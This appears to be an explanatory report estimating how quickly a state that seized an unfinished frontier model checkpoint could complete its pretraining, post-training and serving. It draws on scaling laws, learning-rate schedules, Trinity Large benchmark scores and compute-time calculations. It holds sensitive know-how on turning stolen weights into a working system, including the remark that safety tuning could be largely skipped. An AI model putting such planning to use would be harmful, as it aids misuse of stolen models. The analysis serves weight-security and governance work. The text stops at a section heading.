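# From a seized mid-run training checkpoint to a working frontier AI system: how far, and how long

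## What is seized in the middle of a training run, and what is still missing

A frontier AI model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Developers first train such a model on a very large body of text, then train it further until it works as an assistant, and then run it for users. Some proposals for governing AI would divide the first stage between data centres in several countries, so that no one state controls the result. Each data centre would still be on some state's territory, and that state (the host state) could seize it, by force or by law, during the run. The host state would then hold an unfinished model. The work and time needed to turn that model into a usable system depend on what the remaining stages involve and who has to do them.

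### How a developer builds a model

Language models process text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a common word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. For example, "unfinished" might become the two tokens "un" and "finished".

The model itself consists of parameters, a very long list of numbers that a fixed series of multiplications and additions combines with the input tokens to produce an output. Most parameters are weights, which set how strongly one unit of the network acts on another, and people in the field commonly call all parameters "weights". RAND, the American research institute, describes the weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Anyone who has them and the comparatively short program that uses them can run, copy and change the model. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*,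 the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos likens a model with public weights to a helper that "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with".

Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage. The parameters start out as random numbers. The training software feeds in text, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.69, and a probability of one hundredth gives about 4.6. An algorithm then works out which direction of change in each parameter would lower the average penalty, and moves each parameter a small step that way. The learning rate sets the size of the step. The cycle repeats with fresh text until the planned computation is used up, and the model learns grammar, facts and programming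 languages because they all help it predict text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on real numbers. A run is halfway when it has used half of its planned FLOP, but the model at that point is not necessarily half as good as it will be.

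Some hardware will fail during the weeks or months of a training run, so the software saves the model to disk at regular intervals. Each saved copy is called a checkpoint, and training can resume from it. A mid-run checkpoint is one saved before the planned pretraining ends. It normally has as many parameters as the final model will have, but their values still have to change. Developers usually save some of the training algorithm's running statistics with the parameters so that a resumed run continues smoothly.

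At the end of pretraining the developer has a base model, which continues text and does little else reliably. Given a question, it may answer or it may add five more questions, since a list of questions is also a plausible document. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent (a system that carries out tasks over many steps). In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues training on chosen examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts and the training procedure rewards the successful ones. Human preferences may determine what counts as success, or an automatic check may, such as whether a program passes its tests. Safety tuning is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and to stay within what its users authorised.

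Post-training takes a moderate amount of computing and a great deal of labour, according to Bengio and colleagues. They also find that since January 2025 capabilities have improved increasingly through post-training and extra computing at the time of use, and less through model size alone. This trend matters when judging a seized checkpoint, because more of the finished system's value now comes from stages the checkpoint has not yet been through.

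Finally, serving means running the trained model for its users. Every answer requires new computation, so serving needs chips, software and electricity for as long as the model is in use. Developers also combine the model with other components. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that joins several models to a chat interface, content filters and web access.

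### The seizure and what it assumes

Suppose that partners in several countries pretrain one model together, each hosting a share of the chips. Partway through the run, one host state sends police or soldiers into its site, or orders the local operator to hand over control, and shuts the other partners out. Suppose also that the state obtains a mid-run checkpoint that it can read and that contains every parameter.

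This assumption favours the state. Whether a single site holds the whole model depends on how the partners divided the work. In one arrangement, every site keeps a full copy of the parameters, processes different text, and exchanges updates with the others to keep the copies in sync. The disks at any one site contain the whole model. In another, each site holds only some layers of the network and passes intermediate results to other sites. A state that seized one such site would have only part of the model, which cannot run without the rest.

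Encryption could also leave the state with a file that it cannot use. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes hardware that would enforce custody of a model's weights, and suggests that international verification regimes could rely on it. The agenda presents this hardware as something to develop, and it counts protecting weights against the most capable adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security. Partners who planned a shared run with seizure in mind would have good reason to attempt such protection, and they might also arrange to destroy the keys at the first sign of trouble. An estimate that starts from a complete, readable checkpoint therefore gives the state's shortest route to a working system. With only a fragment or an encrypted file, the route is longer and may not exist.

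The assumption is only that the state seizes the model. It may or may not also get the training software, the text that the run had not yet used, and engineers who know how these parts work together. It would presumably get the chips at its own site but not those of its partners, who could meanwhile keep training from their own copies of the model.

### Data centres on other states' soil

The scenario is hypothetical, but large data centres run by foreign operators are already common. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) records the operator's nationality for 775 data centre projects outside the United States. US companies operate 48% of these projects by investment value, which the paper uses as a proxy for computing capacity. The paper describes this as an initial estimate from public data, and it does not measure how many of the sites could take part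 in a frontier training run.

They are interested in legal control. The US government could use American operators to regulate computing already located abroad, and a country that builds data centres at home does not gain digital sovereignty if foreigners run them. In a seizure, the host state would have the advantage because it controls the ground, the power supply and the people inside the building, although the operator's home government can give orders to the company.

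Deals combine these two kinds of control in different ways. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares four American partnerships in the Gulf. The table gives the position it described in October 2025, when some of the terms were still under negotiation.

| Partnership | Physical site | Computing systems | Security framework |
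|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42 (United Arab Emirates) | G42, a firm under effective state control | Microsoft runs its Azure cloud | Binding agreement between the two companies |
| Stargate UAE | G42 | OpenAI, Oracle and other US firms expected to run the core AI systems | General US–UAE partnership, details unresolved |
| Amazon Web Services and HUMAIN (Saudi Arabia) | Ownership undisclosed | Amazon runs the cloud; state-owned HUMAIN builds and runs models | None public |
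| Nvidia and HUMAIN (Saudi Arabia) | HUMAIN | HUMAIN | None public |

The first phase of Stargate UAE alone was to hold about 100,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips, which is within the range that Bengio and colleagues give for pretraining a leading model. A site of that size could carry out a real share of a run. Chavez warns that, without clear legal arrangements, a host's sovereignty over the physical assets "may ultimately override" American influence over them. Even the strictest of the four deals offers mostly financial remedies for a breach, through penalties and arbitration in London. Microsoft also considered a "vault within a vault", which would isolate the chips and weights from the rest of the building. Only the vault could stop the host from taking a checkpoint, because penalties come after the breach and, as Kurosaki (2026) points out in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, nobody can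 recall weights once they have left the developer's control.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a scoping paper with funding from Google.org, also lists theft of weights among the dangers, along with local legal powers, long-term dependence on the host and physical attack. The legal powers come closest to the scenario here. Governments, close allies and adversaries alike, may have lawful authority to compel a company to disclose data or change its operations, so a seizure could begin with a court order. The paper's main example is a physical attack on 1 March 2026, when Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, interrupting power and setting off fire-suppression systems that caused further water damage. This is good evidence that such sites are targets in a conflict, but not evidence of how hosts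 behave, since the attack came from a third country. The paper gives no probability that a host will seize a site, and holds that none of these risks necessarily makes foreign hosting unacceptable.

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Two later episodes come close. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three US security agencies warned that six China-based firms had extracted capabilities from leading American models on a large scale. The firms used distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, so they copied the models' behaviour without taking the weights.

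The other episode involved Fireworks AI, which hosts AI models for other businesses and was breached twice in October 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that intruders reached the company's development machines, along with datasets and "other AI-related data". *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (UNN, 2026), citing Bloomberg, adds that in some cases the attackers could access partially created models. If so, this may be the closest public parallel to the loss of an unfinished model, although the models were probably customers' projects and neither article mentions a frontier developer's weights.

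The absence of confirmed cases is weak reassurance. As Kurosaki notes, a system keeps working normally after someone copies its weights, so a victim may not notice, or may prefer to keep quiet. There is also no precedent for how quickly a state could put a captured checkpoint to use, so any estimate has to come from how long each step takes developers and people who adapt openly available models.

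### Four gaps, three finish lines and two kinds of host

Four pieces of work lie between the mid-run checkpoint and a working frontier system:

- The rest of pretraining. The state has to complete the planned run, or stop early and accept a weaker base model.
- Post-training, which gives the model the ability to follow instructions, to reason at length and to work as an agent.
- Safety tuning. Formally this belongs to post-training, but it deserves a separate entry because a state could choose to leave much of it out.
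- Serving, at whatever scale the state's purpose demands.

How much of this work is necessary depends on what the state wants. The most modest aim is an internal tool, a model that does useful work for a limited number of the state's own staff, such as programmers or intelligence analysts. It can have some flaws and does not need to serve millions of people. A more demanding aim is finished-system parity, where the model is as capable as the system the developers would have released from the same run. That requires the state to complete the developers' pretraining and match their post-training. The hardest aim is frontier parity, where the model matches the best system in the world on the day it is ready. This standard rises while the state works, because other developers continue to improve their models.

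The state's own experience matters as much. A host with a small laboratory has money, a large data centre and experience training or fine-tuning modest models, but no frontier developer. Saudi Arabia, as Chavez described it in 2025, is roughly this case, with a state-owned company, plans for national models and a first order of 18,000 advanced chips. Many other countries may be heading the same way. Kurosaki cites an index that counted nearly 130 national initiatives for independent AI capability in more than 50 countries by January 2026.

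A host with a leading laboratory is a state whose own developers already train and serve models near the frontier. China is an example, whether or not anyone would place part of a shared run there. CBS News reports that the Chinese company Moonshot claims its Kimi K3 model trails the best American systems overall but outperforms some of them on particular tasks.

The time needed depends on which of the three finish lines is the goal and which of the two kinds of host has the checkpoint. It also depends on when the seizure happens, because a run that is nine-tenths complete has much less pretraining left than one that is a third complete. A host with a leading laboratory could use its existing post-training methods and serving software, and would probably be faster at every step. It may also gain less, since its developers could already have a finished model that works well enough as an internal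 tool. For a host with a small laboratory, the checkpoint might be far better than anything it could build itself, but it would have to find or train people who know what to do next.

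## How capable a half-trained checkpoint already is

Before training the seized model further, the host state would want to know what it can already do. Its engineers could estimate this from the share of the run that the partners had completed, or they could load the checkpoint and test it. The standard formula for the estimate implies that the model is almost finished, but the model scores well below a finished one on mathematics and programming tests. Tests also tend to understate what the model could do after a little more training.

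### What a scaling law predicts

Engineers follow a run by its loss, which is the average penalty on the model's next-token predictions. Loss falls in a regular way as developers add parameters and text, and researchers call a formula for this pattern a scaling law. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained more than 400 models for a 2022 paper. People often call it the Chinchilla law, after a model that the team then built on its results:

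L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss of the model at the end of its training.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict every next word.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from having a limited number of parameters.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from having a limited amount of text.

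A, B, E, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the results of real runs. The larger β is, the faster the data term B/D^β shrinks as training goes on.

N does not change after the seizure, so only the data term can still fall. Suppose the state interrupts a run of 17 trillion tokens after 10 trillion. These are the figures for Trinity Large, a model from the American company Arcee AI that provides the best public test of the question. At the end of such a run, the data term is (10/17)^β times its size at the interruption. With β = 0.28, the value Hoffmann and colleagues published, this is 0.86, so the remaining 7 trillion tokens shrink the term by about 14%.

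That exponent has since needed correction. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β down from 0.2849, and that their fitting software had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed. The new fit gives β = 0.3658. Undoing the rounding leaves the answer at 14%, and the new fit raises it to 18%. The same arithmetic works for any moment of seizure:

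| Share of planned tokens completed | Further fall in the data term (β = 0.2849) | Further fall in the data term (β = 0.3658) |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 27% | 33% |
| Half | 18% | 22% |
| 10 of 17 trillion | 14% | 18% |
| Nine tenths | 3% | 4% |

The data term is small by this stage. With the original constants it is about 0.08 at 10 trillion tokens, and with the refitted ones about 0.04, out of a total loss of nearly 2. The last 7 trillion tokens would lower the loss by roughly 0.01, or less than 1%. On average, the finished model would give the correct next token about 1% more probability than the checkpoint does, for example 0.505 instead of 0.5. If loss were all that mattered, the seized checkpoint would be nearly as good as the finished model.

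This result is doubtful for two reasons. Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and the example applies their formula to 17 trillion, 34 times their maximum. The formula also predicts the loss of a finished run, but the seized model comes from the middle of a longer one.

### Why ability lags behind the curve

Many developers keep the learning rate at its peak for most of pretraining and lower it only near the end. While the rate is high, each update overshoots a little, so the parameters keep jumping around good values without settling on them. Marin, an open project that publishes its training logs, splits the loss into a "river", which falls slowly as the model learns, and a "hill", which is the extra loss caused by the jumping and disappears as the rate comes down.

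A checkpoint saved while the learning rate is still high has learned more than its scores show. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training* (2024) reports that, across many runs, a constant rate followed by a short cooldown matched the older cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually over the whole run. An assessor should therefore estimate what a mid-run checkpoint would score after a cooldown, and treat its present scores as an underestimate.

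Some experiments indicate how much lowering the learning rate reduces the loss. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) compares models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters trained with and without this decay. Without it, the final loss was higher by 0.071 for the smaller model and 0.127 for the larger one. Marin got another estimate by averaging its model's recent parameters, which smooths out some of their fluctuation. The averaged model's loss on English web text was consistently lower by about 0.015 bits per byte, or roughly 0.05 in the formula's units. All these differences are several times the 0.01 reduction that the formula predicts from the last 7 trillion tokens. They come from small models trained on other data, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that lowering the learning rate reduces the loss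 much more than training on the remaining text does.

The effect on test scores is smaller. In experiments by Yano and colleagues, models trained without learning-rate decay averaged only 1.7 and 0.8 points below the best decayed ones on standard tests. The learning rate alone is therefore unlikely to explain a large gap in ability.

A bigger cause is probably the order of the training data. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes a cooldown, also called mid-training, in which developers lower the learning rate and switch to higher-quality data. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a data plan with three phases in the ratio 13 to 4 to 3. With each phase, the mixture shifted from general web pages towards code, mathematics and science, and the quality within each category rose. A state that interrupted such a run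 late in its first phase would get a model that had read most of its planned text but little of the best of it.

Even a checkpoint seized late in training can miss the richest data. Arcee AI trained a smaller model, Trinity Mini, on 10 trillion tokens in phases of 7, 1.8 and 1.2 trillion. It released a checkpoint, *Trinity Mini Base Pre Anneal*, saved at 8.8 trillion tokens, the end of the second phase. The run was 88% complete, but the learning rate was still at its peak and the model had not reached the final phase, which had the most mathematics and code. Arcee notes that the model had already seen significant amounts of both, and warns against general use without further training. It gives no scores for the checkpoint, so the release doesn't show how much difference the last 12% of training made.

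Context length is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Training on long sequences needs much more memory, so developers usually pretrain on short ones and extend the context at the end. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) sets out the same order for a different model: varied pretraining, annealing, then long-context extension. Trinity Large spent its main run at 8,192 tokens, or about 6,000 English words. This is enough for a long article but not for a large program, a case file, or an agent that has to keep track of many steps.

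Extending the context took little extra text. Sirovatka and colleagues trained on sequences of 256,000 tokens, using a dataset of about 117 billion tokens, less than 1% of the size of the main run. They then tested whether the model could find items planted in a very long text. It scored 0.994 out of 1 at 256,000 tokens and 0.976 at 512,000, a length it had never trained on, but only 0.42 at a million. The dataset was a careful mixture of long documents, whole collections of code and general training text, and the state would have to assemble something similar if the partners had not yet delivered theirs. Partners who feared a seizure could keep this material, and the rest of the late data, away from the host until it was needed.

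### How to test a model that only continues text

Testers usually give a base model a few-shot prompt, because they cannot simply ask it a question and mark the reply. The prompt puts several solved examples (five in a five-shot test) before the real question, so the most likely continuation is an answer in the same form. For multiple-choice questions, the model may not need to write an answer, because a program can compare the probabilities the model gives to the options. For mathematics, the model usually writes out a solution, and a program extracts the final number.

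The format of a multiple-choice test can hide a model's knowledge. *OPEN-1B* (2026) follows a testing standard with two formats. One lists the options with letters and asks for a letter, and the other measures the probability the model assigns to the text of each answer. OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, had trained on 4 trillion tokens of plain pretraining text when it scored 26.9% with the lettered format on MMLU, a broad test of school and professional subjects. Guessing among MMLU's four options would give 25%. The same model averaged 61.5% over a set of ten tests when the better of the two formats counted for each test. Its low MMLU score may therefore reflect trouble with lettered lists more than a lack of knowledge.

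Format matters less for a large and capable model. Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, the Trinity Large checkpoint at 10 trillion tokens, scored 78.5% on MMLU whether the tester compared answer probabilities or had the model write its answer. Test questions leaked into the training data can still distort results. Marin found questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the final training data of its 32-billion-parameter model. The leak lowered the model's score under the standard prompt to about 22 points below that of the weakest comparable model, because the leaked questions had a different layout. With prompts in that layout, the score looked much more reasonable. A state that tested a seized model with one prompt format, without knowing what was in the training data, could make an error of the same size.

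### Trinity Large at 10 and 17 trillion tokens

Trinity Large is a mixture-of-experts model with 398 billion parameters, of which about 13 billion are active for any one token. According to Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, the project cost about $20 million, a small sum compared with what frontier developers spend. The model is useful here because the company released both the checkpoint at 10 trillion training tokens and the finished base model, *Trinity-Large-Base*, at 17 trillion. Scores are percentages of correct answers, and the last column gives the share of the checkpoint's wrong answers that the finished model eliminated.

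| Test | Subject | At 10 trillion tokens | At 17 trillion tokens | Wrong answers eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | General-knowledge facts | 81.0 | 83.3 | 12% |
| MMLU | School and professional subjects | 78.5 | 82.6 | 19% |
| BBH | Varied reasoning puzzles | 57.8 | 65.7 | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 51.6 | 66.0 | 30% |
| MATH500 | Competition mathematics | 48.2 | 65.2 | 33% |
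| MBPP+ | Short Python programs | 81.0 | 88.6 | 40% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 80.4 | 91.4 | 56% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 40.9 | 43.9 | 5%, within error |

The gain on GPQA Diamond is smaller than the standard error of about 3.5 points on each score, so it could be due to chance. On WinoGrande, a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to, the finished model scored slightly lower than the checkpoint, again within error.

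The model had most of its factual knowledge by 10 trillion tokens, and the last 41% of the run improved it only modestly. Mathematics and programming improved much more, and Arcee increased both subjects in the later data. A ratio of 13 to 4 to 3 between the three phases puts the end of the first at about 11 trillion tokens in a run of 17 trillion. Arcee's announcement gives the phases as 10, 4 and 3 trillion, which would put the checkpoint exactly at the end of the first. Either way, the checkpoint had seen no data from the second and third phases.

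Between the two releases, Arcee added 7 trillion tokens, lowered the learning rate, enriched the data mixture and extended the context. Nobody has published a version of Trinity Large with only one of these changes, so the effect of the late data cannot be separated from that of the other changes here. Some of the improvement may also come from practice in the format of the tests. Arcee lists no instruction data for either model, but Sirovatka and colleagues report that the context-extension mixture included question-and-answer material, partly to preserve the ability to learn from few-shot prompts.

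Marin tested the finished base version of Qwen 2.5 32B, an older model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about a twelfth as many parameters as Arcee's Trinity. It scored 80.8 on MMLU, 57.9 on MMLU-Pro and 89.3 on GSM8K, ahead of the 10-trillion-token Trinity checkpoint on all three, and trailed it by about 2 points on GPQA. The two teams may have used different test settings, so small differences mean little. These scores support a more modest claim than that of Lucas Atkins, Arcee's chief technology officer, who told the technology news site VentureBeat that the checkpoint was "already one of the best performing base models in the world". Because Qwen 2.5 32B is free to download, a state that seized a checkpoint like this one would have gained little on these tests until it trained the checkpoint further. A checkpoint from a much larger frontier run would presumably start from a higher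 level.

### What other public runs add

Marin's 8-billion-parameter model helps separate the effect of more training text from the effects of annealing and higher-quality data, which are mixed together in Trinity Large. The team annealed the model once by lowering its learning rate, ending at 4.78 trillion tokens, and tested it. They then raised the learning rate, continued with new text, and annealed the model again, ending at about 12.7 trillion tokens. Both tested versions had therefore been through annealing and some higher-quality data. MMLU rose from 65.3 to 67.6 and GSM8K from 50.9 to 61.3, a small gain for more than two and a half times as much text.

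The team also trained the early version briefly on synthetic mathematics data at a low learning rate. Its GSM8K score rose from 50.9 to 61.1, almost the level that the full run reached after another 8 trillion tokens. The data came from the same collection in which Marin later found leaked test questions, so part of this gain may not be real learning. The score on MATH, a harder test, rose by less than 3 points. Still, the result suggests that an early model can trail a late one in school mathematics mostly because it has seen less of the right data, which a state could supply without finishing the run.

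Marin ran two cooldowns of its 32-billion-parameter model from the same checkpoint, at about 5.4 trillion tokens. Both lasted about 1.07 trillion tokens and followed the same learning-rate schedule, but for the second the team improved the mathematics and code data and shuffled the text better. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, the model scored 29.3 after the first cooldown and 42.7 after the second. Its MATH score rose from 10.4 to 15.3, while MMLU changed by less than 2 points. The better final data, with some help from better shuffling, therefore made the model much better at programming without extra training tokens. A state that finished a seized run with ordinary web text could end up with a model well short of the one the partners had planned.

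The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI offer weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *OPEN-1B* reports that OLMo 2 1B scored 3.3% on GSM8K after its 4 trillion tokens of plain pretraining. The finished 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which went through mid-training on selected data, scored 67.6% when Marin tested it. The second model is seven times larger, so the difference does not isolate the effect of the data.

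The open project LLM360 has published intermediate checkpoints of two 7-billion-parameter models, Amber and Crystal, but they are less useful to an assessor. Marin measured Amber at 26.6% on MMLU and 4.4% on GSM8K, which is too low to show how mathematical ability develops late in a run.

Many other checkpoint series are public, and researchers use them mainly to study how learning unfolds. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) follows OLMo, LLM360 and the older Pythia models through roughly their first trillion tokens. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) follows Apertus 8B to 15 trillion tokens and OLMo 3 7B to 6 trillion. The largest model in either paper has 13 billion parameters. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) covers 56 checkpoints of models with the same general design as Trinity Large, but it compares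 their internal units, which is little help in judging how useful an early checkpoint is. Trinity Large is the only model here with hundreds of billions of parameters and scores from both the middle and the end of pretraining, and one run is a weak basis for predicting another.

### Why the scores understate the model

A few-shot test may miss much of a model's ability because the model has had no instruction training. Sirovatka and colleagues gave the finished Trinity Large base model relatively light post-training, because they had spent most of their cluster time on pretraining. Its score rose from 43.9 to 63.3 on GPQA Diamond and from 66.0 to 75.3 on MMLU-Pro. The last 7 trillion tokens of pretraining had raised the GPQA score by 3 points, compared with 19 from post-training. Some of the increase on both tests may come from the settings, because Arcee used separate test suites for the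 base and post-trained models. Arcee has since released *Trinity-Large-Thinking*, a version trained to reason at length.

Nobody has published the equivalent experiment on the 10-trillion-token checkpoint. That checkpoint would probably also gain a good deal from post-training, since it already has most of the knowledge that post-training draws on. Treating its GPQA score of 40.9 as a ceiling would therefore be a mistake.

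Unsettled parameters may even be an advantage in fine-tuning. Yano and colleagues fine-tuned all their models on the same set of example answers. The 8-billion-parameter model trained without learning-rate decay went from 0.8 points behind its counterpart with decay on the base tests to 1.1 points ahead after fine-tuning. The smaller model went from 1.7 points behind to 0.3 ahead. According to Yano and colleagues, decay leaves the model in a narrow valley of the loss, where the changes made by fine-tuning quickly raise the loss, while a constant learning rate leaves it in a flatter region, where the same changes raise it less.

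Other developers report the opposite. Arcee states that annealing typically improves later fine-tuning, though it gives no measurements, and Marin's model responded better to fine-tuning after a deeper cooldown. Yano and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning on small models, and the advantage they found was about one point. A small difference in base scores therefore probably does not predict which checkpoint will make the better assistant.

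A good base score does not guarantee easy fine-tuning either. *Experiment 950*, a log from the Marin project, describes a version of the 8-billion-parameter model that did well on MMLU but was very poor at following instructions after fine-tuning. The same recipe had worked for OLMo and Meta's Llama 3. The team got a decent result by using a much higher fine-tuning learning rate and fixing errors in how its software formatted conversations. An experienced laboratory would look for such faults early, but a host with a small laboratory might conclude that the checkpoint itself was bad.

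## Finishing pretraining or stopping early

Once its engineers have tested the checkpoint, the host state has to decide how much more pretraining to do. It can complete the run that the partners planned, which may take its single site many months. Or it can lower the learning rate at once, let the parameters settle, and have a weaker base model within weeks. It can also copy the checkpoint and do some of both. The choice depends mainly on how many chips the state has, how efficiently it runs them, and whether training stays stable.

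### How long the remaining computation takes

The time to complete the run is the computation that remains, divided by the speed at which the state's chips get through it:

T = (1 − f)·C / (n·p·u)

- T is the time in seconds.
- f is the fraction of the planned computation that the partners had completed.
- C is the whole planned computation in FLOP.
- n is the number of chips the state can use.
- p is the peak speed of one chip, in FLOP per second.
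- u is the utilisation, the share of that peak that the job achieves.

In a hypothetical example, a run of 10^27 FLOP is split across five sites of 100,000 chips each, and one host seizes its site when the run is 60% complete. Each chip has a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the figure for Nvidia's H800. At 30% utilisation, the site performs about 3 × 10^19 FLOP per second. The remaining 4 × 10^26 FLOP would take it about 13.5 million seconds, or 156 days. All five sites together would have needed about 31 days, and the other four partners would need about 39 if they carried on from their own copies.

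Utilisation stays far below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Denain and Wu of the research institute Epoch AI estimated what Chinese developers spend on training in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026). For pretraining and supervised fine-tuning they assumed a utilisation of 0.15 to 0.35. They chose values below Epoch's usual ones because the H800 has slower memory and slower links between chips than the better-known H100, although its peak speed is the same. In their simulation the two numbers are the 10th and 90th percentiles, so a real run could fall outside them. Applied to the example, the range gives these times:

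| What the state does | Utilisation 15% | Utilisation 30% | Utilisation 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes the run on its own site | 312 days | 156 days | 134 days |
| Finishes the run on all five sites | 62 days | 31 days | 27 days |
| Stops early and anneals on its own site | 47 days | 23 days | 20 days |

The last row is based on the assumption that annealing takes a tenth of the computation already used, here 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Since 30% is close to the top of the range, 156 days is fairly optimistic. The companies that Denain and Wu studied had trained several large models. A host with a small laboratory, running someone else's software at a scale it has never attempted, could easily start near 15%, and finishing would then take it most of a year.

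These percentages do not apply to reinforcement learning, in which the model spends most of its time generating its own attempts, because generation keeps the chips less busy than pretraining does. Denain and Wu give a utilisation of 5% to 20% for this stage in their main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix describing their simulation, without explaining the difference. At 5% utilisation, the same number of operations takes six times as long as at 30%.

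The timing of the seizure affects how long it takes to finish the run much more than how long it takes to stop early. If the host had seized the site when the run was one third complete, finishing would take 260 days and annealing would take 13. If the run had been nine tenths complete, finishing would take 39 days and annealing 35. Beyond about 91%, the planned remainder is shorter than the assumed anneal, so stopping early saves no time.

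The state can shorten all these times by adding chips from its other data centres or by switching to 8-bit numbers. An H800 has a peak of 1.513 × 10^15 FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers, which would cut the 156 days to about 102 at the same utilisation. Low-precision arithmetic is risky, though, and Arcee stopped using it for some calculations when Trinity Large's training was unstable.

All these times assume that the state has the partners' training code and the text that the run had not yet used. They also leave out experiments, which normally use most of a developer's computing. Denain and Wu put final training runs at 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, and at 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. A state that resumes an existing run avoids much of the experimentation, because the partners have already settled the model's design and main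 training settings. It would still need experiments whenever something failed.

### Why a run can end at almost any point

Whether the state can stop pretraining at any point depends on how the partners planned to change the learning rate. A schedule with a long peak and a late cooldown is called warmup-stable-decay, or WSD, a name Hu and colleagues introduced in *MiniCPM* (2024), a paper on small language models. During warmup, the rate climbs from near zero to its peak so that large early updates don't destabilize a randomly initialized model. The rate stays at its peak through the stable stage, then falls to zero or close to it during decay, when the loss drops suddenly.

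The learning rate in the stable stage does not depend on how long the run will last, so a model that will stop at 10 trillion tokens trains the same way as one that will stop at 20 trillion until the first begins its decay. According to *Power Scheduler* (2024), engineers can start the decay at any time to see how the model behaves, then decide whether to stop or extend the run from the last stable checkpoint. The comparison with the cosine schedule in *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training*, by Hägele and colleagues, suggests that this flexibility does not reduce quality. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) adds that training can resume from any point in the stable stage without harming the model.

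The schedule is common in recent large runs. Nvidia used it for all three of its Nemotron 3 models (*Nemotron 3 Nano*, 2025; *Nemotron 3 Super*, 2026; *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026), and Arcee AI used it for Trinity Large.

Developers also use the learning-rate schedule to get several finished models out of one run. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese project that trained two models on about 10.5 trillion tokens each and published its training process. To get a finished version of its 8-billion-parameter model, the team copied the run's current state, lowered the learning rate to zero on the copy, and let the original continue at its peak learning rate. The copies ended at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens. Each copy's test scores rose quickly once the decay started.

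The host state could use the same method on the seized checkpoint. In the example, it would have an annealed base model after about 23 days and could start post-training it while the main run resumed from the unannealed checkpoint. The full run would then end at about day 179, because the 23 days of annealing would not count towards it.

The state might avoid most of that delay by continuing from the annealed copy and raising the learning rate again. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) tests this method, called WSD-S. It produced better models than ordinary WSD across several computing budgets, but the largest model had only 1.2 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues also began the second phase of their pretraining from the annealed copy at 6.3 trillion tokens, and scores continued to improve. They did not compare this with continuing from the unannealed run, so the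 evidence at larger sizes is only that the method works.

*Through the River* (2025) points out that under WSD the loss often stays nearly flat through the stable stage and drops only when the decay begins, so it is hard to forecast how good the final model will be. The state's engineers could not judge this from the partners' loss records and would have to anneal a copy of the checkpoint to find out.

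### If the partners used a cosine schedule

Under a cosine schedule, the learning rate falls from its peak along half a wave of the cosine function. If it ends at zero, the rate after a fraction x of the run is ½(1 + cos πx) times the peak. That is 35% of the peak when the run is 60% complete and 2% when it is 90% complete.

To finish the planned run, the state would keep following the learning-rate curve. It would need to know the run's planned length, which the training configuration normally contains. Without the configuration, it could estimate the length from a log of past learning rates.

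To stop early, the state would have to lower the learning rate from 35% of its peak to zero over weeks, much faster than the partners had intended. This is probably not a serious problem. The parameters have already partly settled, so the final drop in loss should be smaller than under WSD, and the current test scores should understate the finished model's ability by less.

Extending or branching a run with a cosine schedule is harder, which is why Liu and colleagues rejected that schedule. Lengthening the run changes the developer's planned schedule, and every intermediate checkpoint has already gone through part of the decay. A state that wanted to train beyond the planned end, or add a large amount of its own data, would have to raise the learning rate again. The WSD-S experiments suggest that a model tolerates this, but there is no public test of it on a frontier model whose learning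 rate has already partly decayed.

### How long the anneal has to be

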